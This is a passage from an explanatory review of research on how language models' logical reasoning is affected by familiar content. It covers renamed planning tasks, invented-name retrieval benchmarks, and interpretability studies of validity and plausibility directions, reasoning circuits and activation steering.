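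It is also unclear how much of the problem came from the words' meaning. When the words formed a statement, DeepSeek-R1 still got 82% of the sums right. Its accuracy dropped much further when they formed a request, and language models are trained to respond to requests. Part of the difficulty may therefore have been deciding which instruction to follow. Arguments with unbelievable conclusions don't usually pose this difficulty, because they don't contain a second instruction.

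### Planning with renamed actions

Planning problems offer the longest record of how renaming affects successive generations of models. In Blocksworld, a classic example, a robot hand rearranges blocks by moving one at a time. Suppose a blue block is on a red one, and the goal is to have the red one on top. The plan is to lift the blue block off, put it down, pick up the red block and stack it on the blue one. Renaming the actions doesn't change the rules for when each is possible and what it does, so the same plan works under the new names.

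Valmeekam and colleagues disguised Blocksworld by replacing its terms with real words that have misleading meanings, in a version called Mystery Blocksworld, and with random strings in a second version. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) explains that the disguise was meant to show whether models reason abstractly or rely on the meanings of action names. GPT-3 solved none of the 600 Mystery problems. *PlanBench* (2022), the benchmark that grew out of this work, reports that GPT-4 solved 4.3% of the Mystery problems and 2% of the random-string ones.

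These problems were small, with three to five blocks and plans of at most 16 steps. Yet *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that, as of September 2024, the best ordinary model it tested, Llama 3.1 405B, solved only 62.6% of them with the usual names. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8% with the usual names, 52.8% of the Mystery problems and 37.3% of the random-string ones. This was a large advance on earlier models, but o1-preview still scored 60 points lower with random strings than with the usual names.

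Both GPT-4 and o1-preview did better with misleading words than with random strings. Similarly, in deduction about family relations, GPT-4 had done better with swapped names than with symbols. Losing familiar words seems to have hurt these models more than false meanings did, though part of the reason may be how models split strings into tokens.

#### From GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used much harder problems, with 45 newly generated tasks in each of eight domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. A program checked every plan, and the models could not use tools. In the disguised version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, objects and relations. The last row shows Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won a track of the 2023 International Planning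 Competition.

| System | Solved with usual names (of 360) | Solved with random strings (of 360) | Loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026, solved almost as many disguised tasks as the planning program, which the disguise cannot affect. Chance could explain much of its loss of 14 tasks, but GPT-5's loss of 53 is clearly real. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4.1 to training for reasoning. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in other ways, so comparing them is weaker evidence than giving one model both kinds of prompt.

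Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised a disguised problem from its structure, which could have let it draw on solutions seen in training. It identified Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, even though every name was a random string. It consistently recognised four of the eight domains and never recognised the other four. The number of tasks it solved fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. Recognition therefore can't explain why it performed so well with the random strings.

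Disguising the tasks made the model's reasoning substantially longer, and it sometimes reached the limit of 65,536 tokens. A model with a lower token limit might have lost more accuracy. A test that records only correct answers can miss this increase in length, which also matters to anyone who pays for each token.

In these planning tests, familiar wording helps in a different way than it does in belief-bias tests. The name "pick up" suggests when an action might be useful, but it doesn't make a wrong plan seem true. The shrinking losses show that newer models depend less on such hints, but those losses are weaker evidence that the models would reject an invalid argument with a believable conclusion.

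### Renamed people and places

*SynthWorlds* tests what happens when a model has to find the relevant facts before it can reason from them. It has two matching collections of about 6,300 documents each. One uses real names, while the other replaces them, so that Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale, but ordinary knowledge about cities and universities still applies. A typical question is who Ryan Reynolds's birthplace was named after. To answer it, the model has to identify the city as Vancouver and then find that it was named after George Vancouver.

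Without documents, the six models scored about 20 on a 100-point scale with real names and close to zero with invented ones. This gap of about 20 points comes from remembered facts. A single search of the documents raised scores with both kinds of names but didn't close the gap, which grew by 4 points for GPT-5-mini. Alternating between searches and written reasoning narrowed the gap by 5 points for GPT-5-mini and 10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with having no documents.

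When the researchers supplied every necessary document, along with some irrelevant ones, the models did at least as well with invented names as with real ones. The remaining gap in the search conditions therefore came largely from failing to find the right documents. Given the facts, the models could combine them without knowing the names, and remembered facts about real names may even have distracted them.

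A second task showed how models use such knowledge in their steps. The models had to follow links from one page to another, for instance from Geoffrey Hinton to Ryan Reynolds. With only the links visible, the success rates of GPT-5-mini and the two Kimi K2 models were about 30 percentage points higher in the real world than in the invented one. One of the Kimi models was a "Thinking" version, so training for reasoning had not removed the advantage. In the real world, GPT-5-mini mentioned something in its reasoning that it had not yet seen on any page in 48% of its steps, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 60%. Showing them the full text of each page reduced these shares to 35% and 15%.

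Using remembered facts to choose a link is sensible, and nobody had told the models to ignore what they knew. But it shows that written reasoning can bring in outside knowledge as readily as it can set it aside. Relying on remembered facts also led to an error in the argument about cows and birds.

### Training on problems without content

Reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. If those problems contain only meaningless words, training can't reward a model for relying on beliefs about the subject. Wang and colleagues trained models this way on ScaleLogic, whose problems use random strings as properties.

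They measured how many training steps *T* a model needed to reach 90% accuracy on proofs of depth *D*, and found that

*T* ∝ *D*^γ.

With only "if–then" rules, the exponent γ was 1.05, so doubling the depth roughly doubled the training needed. With "and", "or", "not" and "for all" added, γ rose to 2.60, and doubling the depth took about six times as much training.

The training also helped on problems with ordinary content, raising average accuracy on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning by up to 10.7 points in the richest setting. Training with only "if–then" rules brought smaller gains, which levelled off early. A model can thus learn something useful about reasoning from problems that have no familiar content. But the eight benchmarks don't test cases where belief and logic conflict, so the gains could come from better planning of long solutions, with no change in the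 model's bias towards believable conclusions.

### What computer-checked proofs add

The strongest evidence that AI systems can produce long valid derivations comes from mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-open conjecture about how closely computers can approximate the best solution to certain hard tasks. OpenAI released the proof on October 6, 2026, and also released a version in Lean, a language in which a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones. The checker rejects an invalid step however believable the theorem is. The proof therefore rules out the claim that language models can only imitate the look of an argument, but it doesn't show that they ignore how believable a conclusion is when they judge everyday arguments. A system searching for a proof can make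 many attempts and discard those that fail, whereas a benchmark counts every wrong answer. In mathematics, a sound hunch about which statements are true also helps the search. And when someone asks a chatbot whether an argument about diet or crime is valid, usually no proof checker has examined the answer.

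## How validity and plausibility are represented inside models

Two models can reach the same score in different ways, and a benchmark does not always reveal the difference. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks to complete word patterns. Each problem showed an example whose third word repeated either the first or the second, followed by two new words, and the network had to add a third by the same rule. Some networks trained on problems in which any word could fill either of the first two positions. For others, each word was restricted to one of those positions, so a network could tell the rule from the example's third word alone. Both kinds of network scored close to 100% on new problems like those they had trained on.

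Li and Webb then altered the networks' internal activity at the example's third word, replacing the activity typical of one rule with the activity typical of the other. The first kind of network switched to the answer that the other rule would give in 98% of trials, while the second kind almost never did. Researchers can also expose this shortcut with questions that reverse the words' usual roles, at least in networks with a small vocabulary, but they have to suspect a shortcut before they can write such questions.

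### Activations, directions, probes and steering

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, usually a few thousand, and updates the list in a series of layers. These numbers, called activations, are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in this space is a particular way of changing all the numbers together.

Some directions correspond to concepts. To find one for believability, a researcher can subtract the average activation for unbelievable statements from the average for believable ones. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from the activations, for instance by measuring how far a point lies along a direction. Steering means adding a direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model is running to see whether the answer changes. Researchers usually measure how far two directions overlap with cosine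 similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the model answers "valid" whenever the first is above zero. The validity direction is (1, 0). Suppose also that a believable conclusion adds (0.6, 0.8) to the activation. Both directions have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. An invalid argument with neutral words lies at (−0.4, 0), and the model rejects it. With a believable conclusion, the same argument lies at (0.2, 0.8), and the model accepts it. Subtracting (0.6, 0.8) would restore the correct answer. If believability had added (0, 1), which is at right angles to the validity direction, the argument would have moved to (−0.4, 1) and the model would still have rejected it.

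### Two overlapping directions

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for this kind of overlap in the ten open models they had tested with and without chain of thought. To find the validity direction in each layer, they averaged the activations at the last token before the answer, separately for arguments the model called valid and those it called invalid, then took the difference. The plausibility direction came from a separate task, in which the model judged single statements such as "All evergreens are pines" true or false. In both tasks they grouped the items by the model's answers rather than the correct ones, because they wanted to know what the model treated as valid or true.

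Each direction was tested by steering against the model's original answer and counting how many answers changed. Steering with either direction could reverse nearly every answer on its own task in late layers, but almost none in early layers. In the layers where steering worked well, the validity and plausibility directions of Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64, or an angle of about 50 to 61 degrees. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would almost always be nearly perpendicular.

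The researchers also compared validity with two control concepts: whether a request is harmless, and whether one category contains another. The similarities ranged from −0.17 to 0.13. The category task used the same nouns as the syllogisms, so shared vocabulary cannot explain the overlap between validity and plausibility.

The overlap also affected the models' answers. Adding the plausibility direction while a model judged an argument could turn "invalid" into "valid", and subtracting it could do the opposite. Nine of the ten models had at least one layer in which steering with the other task's direction reversed more than 75% of the answers. In the tenth, Qwen3-4B, it reversed about half.

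However, the shared part of the two directions may represent a general "yes" rather than believability. "Valid" and "true" are both affirmative answers, and a model's late layers largely determine its next word, so steering along either direction might push the model towards any affirmative answer. The controls do not rule this out, because "harmless" is not clearly a "yes". A stronger control would be a true-or-false question unrelated to everyday beliefs, such as whether a random string contains a certain letter.

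#### Alignment and the size of the content effect

If the overlap causes the content effect, models with more closely aligned directions should show a larger effect. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this with 57 results from the ten models, using up to three wordings of each prompt. Each 0.1 increase in cosine similarity was associated with a content effect about 5.6 points larger (95% confidence interval: 1 to 10 points). At the same similarity, the effect was about 19 points larger when models answered without reasoning step by step.

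Part of the overlap between the validity and plausibility directions may come from the method. Because the validity direction depends on the model's own answers, a model with a large content effect has more believable arguments in its "valid" group. Without chain of thought, 75% of the test arguments that Qwen2.5-7B called valid had believable conclusions, compared with 38% of those it called invalid. The difference between the group averages would therefore include some believability even if the model represented the two concepts separately. But the method cannot explain the whole overlap, because Qwen3-14B answered nearly every item correctly with chain of thought and its two directions were still closely aligned.

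Chain of thought greatly reduced the content effect but made no significant difference to the overlap across the ten models, so the overlap does not explain that reduction. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured activations only just before the final answer, so they could not see what happened while the model wrote its steps. By then, the written reasoning may have made the correct answer so clear that the overlap rarely mattered.

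Models' representations of validity and plausibility may overlap because of the training text, though the cause has not been established. Most valid arguments that people write also have true premises, so few valid arguments in the training text are implausible.

#### A vector that reduces the effect

Finally, Bertolazzi and colleagues tried to remove the bias. They subtracted the average activation during the plausibility task from the average during the validity task and multiplied the difference by 1.5. They then added the result to the activations in one layer while the model judged arguments without writing out its reasoning steps. The table gives the results for two models. The two accuracies after steering were calculated from the published overall accuracy and content effect.

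| Model | Supporting items (% correct) | Conflicting items (% correct) | Content effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, before | 99 | 64 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, after | 86 | 79 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, before | 97 | 76 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, after | 99 | 95 | 4.3 |

Steering raised Qwen2.5-32B's overall accuracy only from 81.6% to 82.2%. It mainly spread the mistakes more evenly, making the model worse on supporting items and better on conflicting ones. Qwen3-14B's overall accuracy improved much more, from 86.5% to 96.7%. But the paper's main table also gives 96.7% for this model with chain of thought, so one of the figures may be a copying error. The researchers also chose which layer to steer by comparing results across layers, apparently on the test items themselves, which would make the gains look somewhat larger than they are.

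Adding this vector moves every argument by the same amount in the layer where it is applied. Believable and unbelievable arguments stay as far apart as before, so the vector does not separate validity from plausibility in that layer. Any reduction in the content effect must come from the arguments' new positions relative to the model's threshold, or from later layers responding differently to them.

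### Mechanisms that work without familiar words

A direction shows where information is, but not how the model computes it. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied the computation in GPT-2 Medium, a small 2019 model with 345 million parameters. They gave it the text "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and compared the probability of the correct ending, C, with that of B.

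They looked for a circuit, a small set of the model's components that produces its preference for C. They examined attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. To find the important heads, they changed the second B to a new letter, which breaks the link between the premises. They then copied activations from the original run into the altered run, one component at a time, to see which restored the preference for C.

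The circuit corrects a mistake. Some early heads favour B because "all A are" came before B in the first premise. Other heads detect that B has occurred twice, and one head then lowers the probability of B. Further heads carry C to the end of the text, where it becomes the most likely next word. When Kim and colleagues disabled these heads, performance fell. When they disabled all the other heads instead, performance recovered fully, so the circuit was necessary and sufficient when the terms were letters.

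With ordinary words, the circuit was still necessary. It was also sufficient when the premises were true, but not when they were false, as in "All pilots are people; all people are blond". Another test changed only the first term, such as "pilots", which should not affect the choice between the other two. This had no effect on average with letters, but with words it lowered the log-odds of the correct ending over the wrong one by 0.66, roughly halving the odds, although the effect varied widely. Kim and colleagues concluded that heads carrying knowledge of the world interfere with a mechanism that does not depend on content.

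It is less clear that the mechanism is logical. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, a 2025 position paper, argues that a model trained only to predict text can produce valid conclusions as a by-product of simpler processes. For example, a model can complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to" with "Mary" by suppressing the repeated name. This looks much like suppressing B in a syllogism, where B is the term that appears in both premises.

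GPT-2 Medium's results on other valid forms support this objection. It chose the correct ending 67% of the time on the form above and 84% on its best form, but only 4% to 24% on seven of the 15 forms tested. Those seven include every form in which B comes last in both premises, such as "All C are B; no A are B; so no A are C". Choosing at random between the two terms would give 50%, so the model must have been strongly biased towards the wrong term on these seven forms. The circuit met the tests of necessity and sufficiency on all four forms where accuracy was above 60%, so it applies to more than one form but is far from a general rule of inference.

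#### Symbols in a larger model

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied Llama 3 70B, a model about 200 times larger. They used the task that Li and Webb later adapted, with two solved examples in each problem. For instance, after "lamp river lamp" and "stone green stone", the correct completion of "chair apple" is "chair". The words were random, so the model could not get the answer from familiar associations. It was right 95% of the time.

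Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that handle successive stages:

- In early layers, heads compare the words in each example and mark the third as a repeat of the first or of the second.
- In middle layers, heads use these marks to predict which of the two the next word should repeat.
- In late layers, heads look up the actual word and produce it.

To separate a word's role in the pattern from the word itself, the researchers compared pairs of problems in which the same word repeated the first word in one problem and the second word in the other. Copying activations between these problems changed the answer as predicted. Disabling the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly brought the probability of the correct answer close to zero, while disabling less important heads in the same layers, as a control, had little effect until almost all of them were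 off.

This is stronger evidence of abstraction than a high score alone, but the task is to continue a pattern, not to decide whether a conclusion follows. The abstraction was also incomplete, since activations in the first two stages still carried some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain some content effects. This fits the interference in GPT-2 Medium, but they did not test it with believable and unbelievable content.

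Li and Webb's results suggest why a model might develop such a mechanism. With 100 words and two rules, altering the internal mark for the rule changed the answer in only 5% of trials, even though the networks solved new problems. With ten rules, it changed the answer in 95%. Networks without attention heads developed similar behaviour, so the variety of the training problems seems to matter more than the design of the network. This is another reason to use new strings for every training item.

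### Steering models away from content

If validity is already represented inside a model, steering might make it answer by form without retraining. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, using syllogisms built from about 16,000 combinations of form and nouns. Probes showed that information about validity and plausibility was clearest about three quarters of the way through the layers, so they steered there. Their steering vector was the average activation before correct answers minus the average before wrong ones. They multiplied it by a strength α between −3 and 3 and kept the value that worked best for each model.

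| Model and method | Accuracy (%) | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fixed strength | 58.2 → 73.6 | 44.0 → 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed strength | 78.3 → 85.1 | 30.8 → 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, fixed strength | 85.0 → 83.3 | 8.5 → 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fixed strength | 88.9 → 89.9 | 5.4 → 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fixed strength | 77.8 (no gain) | 17.5 (no gain) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, conditional | 77.8 → 92.6 | 17.5 → 4.0 |

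Response bias increases the content effect here, as it does with SemEval's measure. Llama 3.2 1B's initial figures were close to those of a model that always gives the same answer, so much of its improvement may come from correcting response bias.

The experiments support this reading. A negative α generally raised accuracy on valid arguments, and a positive α raised it on invalid ones, as would happen if the vector simply pushed the model towards one answer. On Llama 3.2 3B, no fixed strength improved the balance of accuracy and content effect. Valentino and colleagues therefore developed a conditional method, K-CAST. For each new argument, it finds the training arguments with the most similar activations, each labelled valid or invalid. If most of these are valid, it steers in the direction that helps on valid arguments, and otherwise in the opposite direction.

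K-CAST raised that model's accuracy the most, by almost 15 points, but it partly supplies the answer. It first uses a comparison with labelled examples to estimate whether the argument is valid, then steers the model towards that estimate. The gain shows that the activations contained better information about validity than the model's answers did, but not that the model has learned to use that information unaided.

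Steering with a fixed strength had side effects, which Valentino and colleagues measured on three of the models. Perplexity, which rises when a model predicts ordinary text less well, increased by 2% to 4% in Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 7B, and by 9% to 12% in Gemma 2 9B. On PrOntoQA's chains of categories, Gemma's accuracy fell from 62% to 52%. The other two models gained 3 to 4 points, but they had started near the 50% expected from guessing. A vector that works for one model or task may also fail for another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a 2026 study, found that steering works better when the activations for the two behaviours are clearly separated.

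#### Aiming for the activations of a problem in letters

Maraia and colleagues replaced the fixed vector with a different target for each syllogism. They paired each syllogism in words with a version in letters and recorded the model's activations for both. They then trained a small network, called an Abstractor, for each of several middle layers. Each Abstractor takes the activation for a syllogism in words and predicts the activation for its version in letters. When the system is used, the model reads the syllogism twice. The system uses the first reading to make the Abstractors' predictions and blends them into the model's activations during the second.

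The method raised the average score of six models on English syllogisms from 58 to 97. The score is accuracy reduced in proportion to the content effect. Although trained only on English, the Abstractors also raised the average from 48 to 86 in six widely used languages, including Chinese and Russian, and from 52 to 68 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

All six models did better on problems in words when steered than they did on problems in letters. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, got about 96% of the problems in words right when steered, but only 83% of the problems in letters. If an Abstractor only removed the content, the two scores should be about the same. The training explains how this difference could arise. The Abstractors learned to imitate only the activations from letter problems that the model had answered correctly and that had the same validity as the argument in words, and to avoid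 activations from problems with the opposite validity. An Abstractor can therefore learn to judge validity itself, as well as to remove content.

Two further results support this explanation. A separate classifier trained to predict validity from the activations was about 95% accurate in English, close to the steered models' accuracy. When Maraia and colleagues used one Abstractor for valid arguments and another for invalid ones, choosing between them with the answer key, accuracy in the six widely used languages was about 100%, so the system can easily make the model give the right answer once it has identified that answer.

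The syllogisms covered only 24 forms, and the researchers balanced the training and test sets by validity but did not reserve any forms for testing. The Abstractors had therefore almost certainly been trained on every form in the test set. Withholding some forms from training would show whether they had learned anything more general.

Perplexity rose by no more than about 5% at the steering strengths the researchers chose, but by more than 10% at much higher strengths. Steering also lowered accuracy more on factual exam questions, in subjects such as geography and biology, than on questions in algebra and formal logic, as one would expect from a method that suppresses content. A user can switch steering off for factual questions, but would first have to identify them.

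### What a successful intervention shows about cause

If a researcher changes only a model's activations and its answer changes, the change in activations caused the new answer. A probe cannot establish that kind of causation. In the two-number example, a probe that read only the second number would detect believable conclusions perfectly, but changing that number would never alter the answer, because the answer depends only on the first.

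Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a milder version of this problem in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared a range of directions for truthfulness and for positive sentiment. The best probes ranked a random example with the concept above one without it 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the simple difference between averages. But the difference between averages was better for steering towards truthful answers. The best probes had only 21% to 64% as much effect when both methods disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

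Bertolazzi and colleagues used the difference between averages and tested it by steering, so this objection has less force against them. But steering shows only that a direction can change the answer, not that the model normally relies on it. A strong enough push in a late layer might produce the word "valid" regardless of how the model reached its original answer. Removing parts of the model's computation is a useful additional test. Kim and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both did this by disabling attention heads, and performance fell. To test the content effect in the same way, researchers could remove the plausibility component from each activation and see whether belief stops affecting the answers.

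All these methods need access to a model's activations, which outside researchers have only for open-weight models. Apart from Llama 3 70B, the pretrained models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and many had fewer than 10 billion. Mechanisms can also differ between models. Kim and colleagues found a similar circuit in Llama 3.2 1B, but in Qwen2.5 the suppression happened at a different position in the text. In larger versions of GPT-2, the heads' contributions became more complicated, possibly because world knowledge interferes more.

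Most of the evidence also comes from syllogisms, although researchers have begun to study other kinds of deduction. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that early, middle and late layers play different roles in reasoning about whole statements, and that the stated facts still influence the computation in late layers on hard problems. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) traced the choice of rules in written deductions to a small number of attention heads. Repeating such experiments with believable, unbelievable and neutral content would show whether the interference found in syllogisms also occurs in longer arguments.
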